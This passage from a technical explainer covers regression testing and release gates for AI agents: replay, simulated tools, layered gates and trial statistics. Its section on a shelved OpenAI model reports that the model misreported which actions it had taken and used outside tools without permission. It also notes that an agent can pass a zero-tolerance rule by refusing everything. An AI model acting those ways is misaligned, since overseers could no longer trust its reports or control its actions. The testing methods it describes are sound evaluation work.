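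The replayed part was always an exact copy, but it was usually short. In 71% of cases it covered only two or three events, and replay raised the reproduction rate by 9.8 percentage points. When it covered at least nine events, the gain was 25.7 points. Partial replay should therefore help most when a long run goes wrong late.

After the replay ends, tool responses and the model's output can both vary. In one original run, Wikipedia returned a normal answer, but in the replay it rejected the request because it had received too many. Luan and colleagues used temperature zero throughout, and the model's output still varied. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each from the start with nothing changed, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A fix that passes one partial replay with a live model may therefore have passed by luck.

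A rerun can also pass for reasons unrelated to the fault. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents couldn't get the weather data, but in one rerun they still gave the accepted answer of 30% and said they had relied on general historical patterns.

Replayed tool calls also don't change anything outside the agent. Suppose the replayed part of a run includes a successful $60 refund, and the agent then looks up the order in the live part to confirm it. The stored response shows that the refund succeeded, but the test database has no refund because the tool never ran. This contradiction didn't exist in the original run. To prevent it, the team has to restore the database to its state at that point in the original run, or run the earlier changes again on a clean copy, before the live part starts.

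### A live model in a simulated environment

Testers have to run a new model or prompt to find out how it behaves, and the tools have to answer requests that nobody predicted. A simulated shop can do this with ordinary code and a database that the testers reset before each trial, as τ-bench does. If the new model requests $60 after the error, the simulated `issue_refund` creates the refund. With this approach, results vary again, so testers need repeated trials.

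Resetting the database may not reset everything. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of a simulated environment partway through 24 runs and restored them. The tools failed at random, as real ones sometimes do. A fixed program replaced the agent, so no model could add variation.

With a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and with a 20% rate, 20 did. The snapshots were identical byte for byte, but they didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Saving that position as well removed every difference.

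The fault was easy to miss because the five copies that Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored from each snapshot all started from the same wrong position, so they always agreed with each other. The fault showed up only when they compared the copies with the original run. The final grades never differed either, because the program retried failed calls. Nobody has measured whether such differences from the original run would change what a real model does.

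They recommend measuring how often a restored run matches the original before relying on it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also proposes reporting the share of actions that match on replay, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that it doesn't give a figure of its own.

### How closely do simulated tools match real ones?

A simulated tool can return the same result every time and still be wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with the real ones, using 50 records of real use, half successful and half not. Before each comparison, the researchers put the simulator in the state the real app had been in, so any difference came from the tool's logic, not its data.

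Simulators built only from the tools' documentation tended to return generic error messages. Those built with data on how the tools behaved reproduced the specific error codes and formats, and scored roughly three times as high on two measures of text similarity.

This matters because agents use error messages to decide what to do next. The shop's real tool returns an error stating that $66 is above the refundable $60, which gives the agent the correct amount. If the simulator returned only "invalid request", an agent that would have recovered in real use might give up in the test. Text similarity is a rough way to measure such differences, because "Refund created" and "refund not created" are very similar as text but should lead an agent to react in opposite ways.

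Some teams simulate the tools with a language model, which saves writing a program for each one. In *SynthTools* (2025), code checks that a call has the right tool name and input types, and a language model then checks subtler conditions and generates the result. The researchers read a sample of these results and had an LLM judge assess thousands more. Such a review can show whether a result is plausible, but a plausible result can still be wrong, for example by giving a refund policy that isn't the shop's. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests seven models in this role more strictly, comparing each simulated step with an answer computed by a program. For a regression suite, ordinary code is better wherever a team can write it, because a model simulating the tools adds another source of variation.

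Simulators also leave out some of the constraints of real use. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) argues that agents tend to focus on accuracy and ignore constraints such as delay. It suggests giving the agent several tools that do the same job at different prices and speeds, to test whether it chooses sensibly.

A simulator that matches the real service today may not match it next month. A team can check for this regularly using MCP-Persona's method, by collecting a few dozen recent calls to the real service, running the simulator from the same starting states with the same inputs, and comparing the results. Calls that ended in errors should make up a large share of the sample, since the documentation is least likely to describe them accurately.

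## Why are deterministic offline suites used as release gates?

Stubs, recordings and simulators take a lot of work to build, and they gradually stop matching the systems they replace. Teams build them anyway because a deterministic offline suite lets them trace a failure to its cause, runs quickly, can't harm a customer and doesn't raise false alarms. The suite can't harm customers because it runs offline, whether or not it is deterministic. However, a suite that never runs the live model can't test the agent's decisions.

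### Tracing a failure to one change

Suppose the shop's developers merged 64 changes this week, and one of them stopped the harness from passing tool errors to the model. A test with a scripted model detects this every time. The developers run it on the version halfway through the list. If the test fails, the faulty change is in the first half, and otherwise it's in the second. Each run halves the number of changes left to check, so six runs find the faulty one.

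The same search is much less reliable with a live model. Suppose a fault makes the agent fail in 30% of trials, while sound versions never fail. A faulty version then passes a single trial 70% of the time, which sends the search into the wrong half. Each version tested has an even chance of containing the fault, so the chance that six single trials find the right change is:

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3)⁶ ≈ 0.08

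Ten trials per version would raise this to about 92%, but the search could then take 60 trials instead of six.

Everything except the suspect change also has to stay the same, including the tests. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a method for specifying and testing companies' agents. When a team using this method revises its tests, it reruns both the old and new versions of the agent on the revised tests.

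A deterministic suite can only find faults in the parts it runs. *Use your eval as a CI gate with Agents CLI* (2026), by an engineer at Google Cloud, points out that a one-line change to an agent's instructions can make its answers worse while the unit tests keep passing.

### What a check costs

Tests that don't call a model take little time and use no tokens. In a three-case example from Song, such tests caught a fault in under 0.05 seconds, so a developer could run them after every edit.

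Live tests are sometimes fast enough to run on every change, though. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes a company that ran its live agent through a test suite whenever somebody merged code into the main branch. The median run took about seven minutes, and each additional test added about six seconds. The largest suite, with 133 tests, took about 13 minutes. Running each of those tests five times would have taken a little over an hour, or less if the tests had run in parallel.

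Those tests were short conversations. When each programming task in a suite runs for hours, developers can't wait for the suite after every edit, and token costs grow with every trial. Time and cost are therefore strong reasons to use deterministic checks when tasks are long or need many trials, but weak reasons for a small suite of short tasks.

### Keeping customers out of the test

In an offline test, an agent can make mistakes such as refunding the wrong person without anyone losing money. This benefit doesn't depend on determinism, because a live model in a simulated shop is as harmless as a scripted one, provided none of its actions reach a real service.

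Cutting off the network also protects the results from outside changes like those that broke some Terminal-Bench tasks. Jarmak recommends denying network access by default and, when a task needs a particular service, either replacing that service with a controlled substitute or recording its responses.

### A gate that people believe

Google's developers began to dismiss real failures after seeing too many false alarms, and developers could easily do the same with a gate built on a live agent. Jarmak notes that if every trial of every task must pass, the chance that a grading error blocks a good release grows with the number of tasks and trials. A deterministic check avoids this problem because it starts to fail only when something has changed.

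If the test computer can't start or the grader is missing, Jarmak would block the release but record an infrastructure error instead of an agent failure. The version hasn't been tested, so it shouldn't be released, but recording an agent failure would mislead developers about what has changed.

A check that always returns the same result can be wrong every time. Engineers notice a flaky test because its results vary, but a test with an outdated stub keeps passing, so the error can go unnoticed until a customer complains.

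### A layered gate

Teams can combine several kinds of test so that each catches problems the others miss. *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends four layers: tests of single components, of several components together, and of the whole agent, plus shadow testing. In shadow testing, the new version processes real requests alongside the old one, but customers get only the old version's answers. The new version's tool calls must not take effect, or it could, for example, issue a refund that the old version has already issued.

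For the shop, a layered gate might work like this:

1. **On every change:** The team runs unit tests, tests with a scripted model and full replays. These check, for example, that the refund tool refuses $66 and that the harness passes the error on.
2. **Before release:** The live model attempts each task several times in a simulated shop. This shows how often it recovers from the error and requests $60.
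3. **After release:** The new version first handles a small share of real requests, and the team can switch back quickly. This exposes it to requests that nobody thought to simulate.

AWS advises teams to rehearse switching back. Otherwise they may first try it during an incident, and only then discover that they lack a permission or that the old instructions don't work with the current tools.

Song adds a small live test to the first step, because scripted tests can't evaluate a new prompt. Before a developer can merge a change, the live model must pass a selection of 5% to 15% of the suite. The selection includes every safety scenario, every scenario for the rules being changed, every previously fixed fault, and a few ordinary requests. Song forbids using a cheaper model for this test, since models differ in how well they follow instructions.

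What each layer runs determines how useful it is after a particular change:

| What changed | Deterministic checks | Live trials in a simulated environment | Limited exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness or tool code | Run all of them | Run the safety tasks and the tasks that use the code | Brief |
| Prompt | Run all of them, though they can't judge the wording | Run the whole suite | Needed |
| A tool's inputs, results or description | Update the stubs and recordings, then run all of them | Update the simulator, then run the safety tasks and every task that uses the tool | Needed |
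| Model | Run all of them, with samples of the new model's output | Run the whole suite, with the most trials | Needed, starting with very few customers |
| Tasks or graders | Test the graders on known good and bad results | Rerun or regrade both versions of the agent | Not needed |

Jarmak is stricter and would rerun the whole live suite after a change to the model, prompt, tools, surrounding code, test environment or grader. That rule is easier to follow and suits the small suites Jarmak recommends starting with. With a large suite of long tasks, rerunning everything after a one-line bug fix would be very expensive.

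When a supplier retires a model and forces a team onto a newer one, Song treats the move as a release, even though the team hasn't changed any code.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes similar rules for banks. Each agent would have a document stating what it may do and under which controls, and which changes would cancel its approval. Those changes include a new area of work, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, and any change to the model or harness that could alter tested behaviour. Smaller changes would require only partial retesting, or none.

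All these rules depend on somebody noticing the change. Hsu and colleagues mention an alternative in which approval lapses after a set number of days unless the bank renews it with fresh information. An expiry date would also catch changes that a supplier makes without telling anyone, though possibly weeks late.

AWS also describes five stages in how companies test agents. At the first, people inspect a few outputs by hand, approve releases by email or chat, and have never tested rolling back a release. Companies add automatic component tests at the second stage, and all four layers are standard by the third. AWS doesn't estimate how many companies have reached each stage. Adding a live gate has become easier. Since version 1.13.0, described in November 2026, Google's Agents CLI has let teams block changes whose average score falls below a set minimum, though this doesn't show how many teams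 use the feature.

### Thirty-eight runs of one gate

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* followed one gate for four weeks, through 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases. The agent was a marketing assistant, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, that the company hadn't yet released to outside customers. The main test suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios as the team added requests from its own use of the agent, attempts to manipulate it, and questions designed to make it invent facts.

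The agent ran live, so its answers could vary. Only the rule that turned its scores into a verdict was fixed:

| Measure | Needed for release | Roll back if below |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | 80% | 56% |
| Research conversations that kept their context | 90% | 63% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% |
| Answers citing a source when they needed one | 80% | 56% |
| Response time, for all but the slowest 5% of tests | Under 15 seconds | |

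The gate promoted a version that met all five standards. If any score was below 70% of its standard, the verdict was to roll back. Otherwise, the gate held the version for a person to examine.

Of the 38 verdicts, 36 were promotions, none were holds and two were rollbacks. In both rollbacks, the agent completed 100% of its tasks but cited a source in only 50% of the answers that needed one. A gate based only on task success and speed would have promoted both versions, which is good evidence for measuring several metrics separately.

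The two rollbacks are weak evidence that the gate catches regressions. They occurred in the first two runs of the study, so they exposed a weakness that was there from the start rather than damage from a later change. The next 36 runs all passed the gate. The study reports that no promoted version led to a later rollback, but that result relies on the same gate, and there were no outside customers whose experience could have contradicted it.

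The comparison with simpler gates has a similar problem. The study defines a severe failure as a version that falls below the full gate's own rollback line, so the full gate couldn't have missed one.

A check of 60 answers suggests that the gate missed some faults. An LLM judge rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had accepted, for reasons such as text that broke off or features that didn't exist. The judge also accepted 13 of the 20 that the gate had rejected, since slowness and wrong internal routing don't show in the text of an answer. Two people who read the same answers agreed with the gate only 67% and 63% of the time, and the second person's agreement was no better than chance (κ = 0).

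The published pseudocode also contains a mistake. It blocks a version if any measure is below its standard, which makes sense for success rate but not for response time, where lower is better. All 38 runs were faster than the 15-second standard, so this rule would have blocked all of them. The team promoted 36, so its real gate must have treated response time differently. A team can guard against such mistakes by running its gate on a few invented sets of scores, some good and some bad, and checking which ones it blocks.

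### Floors, comparisons and forbidden actions

The marketing assistant's gate used absolute floors, meaning minimum scores that don't depend on how the previous version did. Between runs 26 and 27, which both used 106 tests, task success fell from 97.2% to 91.5%, a difference of six tests. The drop may have been chance, or a change may have broken something, but the gate promoted the version without flagging it because 91.5% is well above the 80% floor.

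Comparing each version with the previous one would have drawn attention to the drop. A comparison isn't enough by itself either. If each release may be one point worse than the last, an agent can lose ten points over ten releases without ever being blocked. A gate therefore needs both, plus a separate rule for actions that the agent must never take:

Release only if F = 0, q_new ≥ q_min and q_new ≥ q_old − d

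Here F is the number of forbidden actions in all trials, q_new and q_old are the success rates of the two versions, q_min is the floor, and d is the largest drop the team will accept.

To compare two versions fairly, a team must still be able to run the old one. Jarmak advises rerunning at least some of the old version's tests on current equipment, because a stored score may reflect a service or computer that has since changed. If the old version now fails too, the release should wait until somebody knows why. Jarmak also has teams write down the release rule before the test, so that they can't excuse a lower score from a version they like.

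The separate rule is needed because an average can hide a forbidden action. If 19 answers score 5 out of 5 and one scores 1 because it reveals another customer's address, the average is 4.8, which still passes an Agents CLI threshold of 4.

Suppose a new version of the refund agent settles 20 more requests per 1,000 without human help, saving the shop $5 each time. But it also sends $2,000 to the wrong account once per 1,000 requests. Its success rate rises by almost two points, yet the shop loses a net $1,900 per 1,000 requests. The success rate doesn't reflect this loss because it counts every request equally, even though some can do far more harm than others.

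Song illustrates the same problem with an agent that approves product reviews. A developer edits the prompt so that the agent sends fewer angry reviews to human staff. The agent gets five trials at each of 200 cases, and passes a case only if all five succeed. The numbers are invented:

| Type of case | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 114 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| Unclear or outdated policy | 38 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
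| Cases the agent should settle itself | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Reviews containing personal data | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| All cases | 182 of 200 (91%) | 191 of 200 (95.5%) |

(Song gives the second total as 93.5%, which doesn't match the counts.) The new prompt is better overall, but the agent now publishes reviews containing customers' email addresses. Song's gate requires a perfect score on safety rules, so it blocks the new prompt. Hsu and colleagues likewise withhold approval from an agent that falls below a safety floor, however well it performs on average.

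The marketing assistant's gate was much more lenient, since it would have allowed the release of a version that failed 5% of the safety tests. The safety score was 97% in 20 of the 38 runs, and the same one or two tests may have failed in all 20 without ever blocking a release.

An agent can satisfy a zero-tolerance rule by refusing all requests, so Song also limits how often it may refuse or escalate a case that it could have settled. Because a single false alarm from the grader blocks the release, Song checks safety rules with code instead of an LLM judge wherever possible. If a grader can't reach a verdict on a safety rule, the trial counts as a failure.

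The list of forbidden actions should also be short. It should include skipping the identity check but not skipping the calculator. A team that puts every instruction on the list will soon make exceptions, and then the rule no longer protects anyone. Even a perfect score over a few trials doesn't prove that the agent will never take a forbidden action.

### Turning incidents into permanent tests

Song's method starts with a *behaviour contract*, a document that lists what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must decline to decide. Each rule has a permanent number. Business staff and engineers then write scenarios that test the rules. In one, the review agent can't reach the company's moderation policy, and the customer presses it for a best guess. The agent should say that it can't retrieve the policy, leave the review unpublished and pass the case to a person.

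When something goes wrong in real use, the incident becomes a test:

1. Experts remove private data from the record and write a case that reproduces the failure.
2. The case joins the live tests that run before every merge while developers work on a fix.
3. When they merge the fix, the case moves permanently into the set that every future release must pass.

Nobody may delete a failing case to get a release approved, but a review can retire a case if the rule it tests changes. The suite becomes a growing record of the team's mistakes, which is probably more relevant to its customers than any public benchmark.

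Song also wants to keep part of the permanent set hidden from developers so that they can't tune the agent to the answers, and moves a hidden case out of the set if somebody inspects it while debugging. This conflicts with adding fixed incidents to the set, because developers have already seen them. A case based on a fixed incident can show that the old fault hasn't returned, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will handle new requests. Keeping fixed incidents and hidden cases in separate sets would solve this.

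Song tested very little of the method. The only experiment uses a small program, with no language model, that allocates electrical power between two data centres. In one case, a customer needed 600 kW, the second centre had 400 kW available, and the record for the first was missing. An ordinary version of the program treated the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kW. The version written to Song's rules reported that it didn't have enough evidence. In another case, the first centre really had no power available, and both versions correctly reported the shortage.

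That shows how a deterministic test can catch a common and serious mistake. It isn't evidence that permanent incident cases, live tests before merging or the full set of layers reduce failures in real use. Song acknowledges this and calls for a controlled study with a named model.

A team can try the approach without building all of it. Song suggests starting with a contract for one important decision and 8 to 20 scenarios. Jarmak would begin with five to ten tasks from the team's completed work, each with a result that code can check.

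### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than the company's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and hadn't taken, and more prone to pressing ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

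OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had shelved its newest AI model, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The decision resembles the rule for forbidden actions, since greater ability didn't make up for worse conduct. It also shows the value of comparing a new version with its predecessor. But OpenAI hasn't shown that the tests were deterministic or that it based the decision on a rule fixed in advance.

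Testing for these two faults requires repeated trials with the new model itself. Code could do part of the grading, though, such as checking whether the agent asked for permission before using a tool.

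## How many trials does a gate need?

A gate that runs the live model tests only a sample of the agent's behaviour, so it can block a sound version that happened to do badly (a false alarm) or pass a worse version that happened to do well (a missed regression).

A statistical test's significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it is usually set at 5%. Its power is the chance of catching a regression of a given size, and 80% is a common target. With a fixed number of trials and a fixed method, a team can raise power only by accepting a higher chance of a false alarm.

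Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) simulated this trade-off in *AGO AI Quality Gate*. The old version passed 86.5% of cases on average, and the new version was either equally good or 5 percentage points worse. A simple gate approved any new version that scored no more than 3 points below the old one. A stricter gate estimated the probability that the new version was really more than 3 points worse, and blocked it if that probability was 40% or higher.

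| Cases | Simple gate: worse versions passed | Simple gate: unchanged versions held back | Stricter gate: worse versions passed | Stricter gate: unchanged versions held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 40% | 33% | 49% |
| 100 | 38% | 23% | 30% | 30% |
| 200 | 29% | 18% | 22% | 24% |

With its limit at 50% instead of 40%, the second gate passed 30% to 44% of the worse versions, about as many as the simple gate. The improvement therefore came from the stricter limit, not the more elaborate calculation. Even 200 cases are too few here, because a gate that kept false alarms to 5% and caught 80% of these regressions would need about 660 cases per version.

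### Two hundred tests that must all pass

The traditional rule releases a version only if every test passes. Suppose a suite has 200 tests, and a sound agent passes each one 99% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them pass together is:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The gate would block this sound version 87% of the time. For the version to pass 95% of the time, each test could fail only about once in 3,900 runs.

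Failures aren't always independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against simply multiplying reliabilities. If failures cluster, for instance when the supplier's service degrades for an hour, more runs will have no failures and the true figure will be above 13%.

### From 95% to 90%

A gate can instead compare the success rates of the old and new versions. For rates p₁ and p₂ that differ by d, the number of independent trials each version needs is roughly:

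n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a significance level of 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. To tell 95% from 90%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 138 |
| 95% and 90% | 432 |
| 95% and 93% | 2,210 |
| 95% and 94% | 8,155 |

These figures are for a test for change in either direction. A gate that tests only for a drop can use 1.64 instead of 1.96, which reduces 432 to about 340.

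Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point gain on their 500-task benchmark takes about 9 full runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. *AgentAssay* estimates that one complex run on an expensive model costs $5 to $15, so 432 trials of a new version would cost $2,160 to $6,480.

### Showing that failures are rare

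For a serious fault, a team may want evidence that the failure rate is below a fixed limit. If an agent failed 1% of the time, the chance of n trials with no failures would be 0.99ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 trials with no failures show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If one trial fails, the team needs 473 in total. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 trials with no failures.

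This test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

An unreliable agent is more likely to pass a smaller test by luck. Song's perfect-score rule for safety uses only three to five trials of each case. With five trials each, the 20 personal-data cases in Song's review example make 100 trials. An agent with a 1% chance of publishing personal data in each trial would still get a perfect score 37% of the time, if the trials were independent.

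### What a pass rate of 90% can mean

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the agent's true success rate. A method for 95% intervals should capture the true value about 95% of the time. The simplest formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 100%. After 50 passes in 50 trials, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the agent can't fail.

The Wilson interval avoids this. With p as the observed pass rate and z = 1.96, its limits are:

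[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 50 passes in 50 trials, it runs from 92.9% to 100%.

*AgentAssay* turns this interval into one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets "inconclusive". With a required rate of 85%:

| Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
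| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

The third verdict is useful because it distinguishes a bad agent from one that hasn't had enough trials. With one fewer pass, the result in the last row would also have been inconclusive. An agent whose true pass rate is 90% reaches 180 passes only about 56% of the time. If a gate required a passing verdict on each of ten independent scenarios like this one, the agent would get through about 0.3% of the time.

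### Ten trials of one task

The calculations so far assume independent trials. But if the shop runs all 430 trials on the plain $60 refund, it won't learn how the agent handles gift cards.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two sources of variation. For n tasks with T trials each, the variance of the average score is:

σ_b² ÷ n + σ_w² ÷ (nT)

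The first term comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, and the second from differences between trials of the same task. Extra trials reduce only the second term. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = σ_b² ÷ (σ_b² + σ_w²)

On the GAIA benchmark, they measured values from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty level. (Their formula for the margin of error ignores this correlation and treats all nT trials as independent, so it understates the uncertainty about new tasks.)

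Dividing the number of trials by the *design effect*, 1 + (T − 1)ρ, gives the number of independent trials they are worth. With ρ = 0.5:

| Tasks | Trials of each | Total trials | Worth in independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 1 | 430 | 430 |
| 86 | 5 | 430 | 143 |
| 43 | 10 | 430 | 78 |

Repeated trials of one task are worth at most 1/ρ independent trials, which is two in this case, no matter how many are run. The same limit applies when an LLM judge grades one item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

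Even a small correlation can raise the number of runs needed. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study with ten runs on each of 36 facts, a correlation of 0.077 raised the number needed per group from 97 to 164.

For a fixed budget, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend more tasks with fewer trials of each. They calculate that 100 tasks with four trials each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 trials each. They assume a correlation of about 0.83 between trials of the same task, which is higher than any they measured on GAIA, but at 0.5 the reduction would still be 65%.

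A team can find the uncertainty in its own results by resampling them, a method called the bootstrap. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) draws whole tasks first and then runs within each task. To compare two versions of an agent, a team could adapt this as follows:

1. Draw as many tasks as the suite contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, resample the old version's trials and the new version's trials in the same way.
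3. Calculate the difference between the two success rates.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Resampling the tasks shows how the result might change with other tasks of the same kind. If the team only wants to know whether the agent got worse on these tasks, it should keep them fixed and resample only the trials. *PhysDesignBench* did this for three runs of its 26 tasks and got an interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the average score. That narrow interval doesn't show how the agent would do on other tasks.

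### Comparing versions task by task

Running both versions on the same tasks makes a comparison more sensitive, because a hard task is hard for both. Suppose the shop tries each version once on 200 tasks:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 178 | 12 |
| **Old version fails** | 3 | 7 |

The old version passed 95% and the new one 90.5%. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.08, which means that if the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. This is above 5%, so the result isn't significant at the 5% level.

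McNemar's test uses only the 15 tasks on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 happens in about 3.5% of such sets of 15 tosses, so the drop is significant. A common approximation is:

χ² = (|12 − 3| − 1)² ÷ (12 + 3) ≈ 4.27

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With only a few disagreements, the exact coin-toss calculation is better.

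This also prevents the false alarms that Explyt's unchanged agent would cause. Between two runs, about as many of its tasks go from fail to pass as from pass to fail, so McNemar's test finds no evidence of a change.

Each pair should come from a different task. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applied the test to 500 pairs from 100 tasks and acknowledged that pairs sharing a task aren't independent. Song avoids this dependence by using a single verdict for each case.

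Repeated trials are more valuable in a paired comparison than the design effect suggests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, and models that answer about half of them correctly:

| Method | Smallest difference that would be significant |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, average of many answers | 8 points |
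| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, average of many answers | 2 to 4 points |

Adding new tasks is the best use of a budget for estimating how well an agent does in general. Repeated trials help a lot when a gate compares two similar versions on the same suite. Pairing their results by task removes most of the variation in difficulty, and much of what remains is each model's own randomness, which averaging over trials reduces.

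### Fifty scenarios at once

Testing each scenario separately can reveal the loss of one ability that an average might hide, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests 50 scenarios at a 5% significance level and the agent's performance hasn't changed on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which *AgentAssay* uses, limits that overall chance to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 50, the second with 0.05 ÷ 49, and so on. It reports a regression for each p-value until one exceeds its threshold, then stops.

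With this correction, a test with too few trials can't trigger an alarm, however bad the result. If each version gets five trials of each scenario, the worst possible drop in one scenario is from five passes to none. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, the probability of getting that split by assigning the ten results to the two versions at random is 1 in 252, or about 0.004. This is above the first limit of 0.001. Each version needs at least seven trials per scenario for a drop from all passes to none to count as significant.

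A team with few trials per scenario should instead run one paired test on the whole suite and use the results for individual scenarios to decide which transcripts to read. The zero-tolerance rule for forbidden actions still applies.

### Stopping early

If an agent fails its first ten trials, there's little reason to run another 400. But stopping an ordinary significance test as soon as the result looks convincing makes a false alarm more likely. If a team checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first result significant at 5%, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that some existing methods for efficient evaluation of language models have this problem.

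Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows a check after every trial. Suppose the shop considers a success rate of 95% acceptable and 85% unacceptable, and accepts a 5% chance of each error. After each trial, code updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far for an 85% agent divided by their probability for a 95% agent. The ratio starts at 1.

- A pass multiplies it by 0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.895.
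- A failure multiplies it by 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3.

The test rejects the agent when the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 1/19. Otherwise it continues.

The allowed error rates determine the limits. Any series of results that ends in rejection is at least 19 times as likely from an 85% agent as from a 95% agent. The test can reject an 85% agent at most 100% of the time, so it can reject a 95% agent at most 1/19 of the time, or about 5%. The same argument in reverse bounds wrong acceptances.

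Three straight failures give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is above 19, so the test rejects. Two would give only 9. For straight passes, the test needs the smallest n that satisfies:

(0.85 ÷ 0.95)ⁿ ≤ 1/19

n ≥ ln 19 ÷ ln(0.95 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 26.5

It therefore accepts after 27 straight passes. Each failure cancels out about ten passes, so an agent that fails once needs 37 passes.

By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 52 trials for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time and 38 for one that succeeds 85% of the time. A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs about 90. Agents with success rates between these two take longest, so a team also needs a maximum number of trials and a rule for what to do when the test reaches it.

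The tasks should come in random order, because three hard tasks at the start could get a good agent rejected. The agent also has to stay the same throughout. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cautions that the decision to stop may be invalid if the model changes during an evaluation.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes how to adapt a team's existing fixed-size test so that it can stop early. After each result, the method calculates the probability that the full test would reject if the remaining results came from an agent with no regression. It stops the test once that probability is high enough.

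### What AgentAssay measured

*AgentAssay*, published in March 2026, describes an open-source tool that combines intervals, sequential tests and corrections for testing many scenarios. When comparing two versions, the tool reports a failure if a drop in performance is statistically significant and at least as large as the team's chosen minimum. It reports a pass if the drop isn't significant and there were enough trials to detect one. Any other result is inconclusive and goes to a person.

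The tool also summarizes each trajectory as a *behavioural fingerprint*, a list of 14 numbers describing features such as the tools used, the number of steps, errors and cost. A statistical test compares the average fingerprints of two sets of trials, which can reveal a change in behaviour even if the pass rate stays the same.

The main experiment used four models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, with 25 repetitions of each setup:

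| Method | Trials per check | Cost per check | Reported "power" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | $0.287 | 0 |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0 |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 0.86 |
| Full system, using saved trajectories | 0 | $0 | 0.94 |

The sequential test saved 78% of the trials. But it took exactly 22 trials every time, with a standard deviation of zero, because the agents never failed. An agent that always passes reaches the acceptance limit after the same number of trials each time, just as the shop's agent does after 27. For less perfect agents the saving is smaller. With 90% as acceptable and 80% as unacceptable, the paper's formula gives an average of about 54 trials at either rate, roughly half of what a fixed test needs. (The paper itself prints 52 and 34.)

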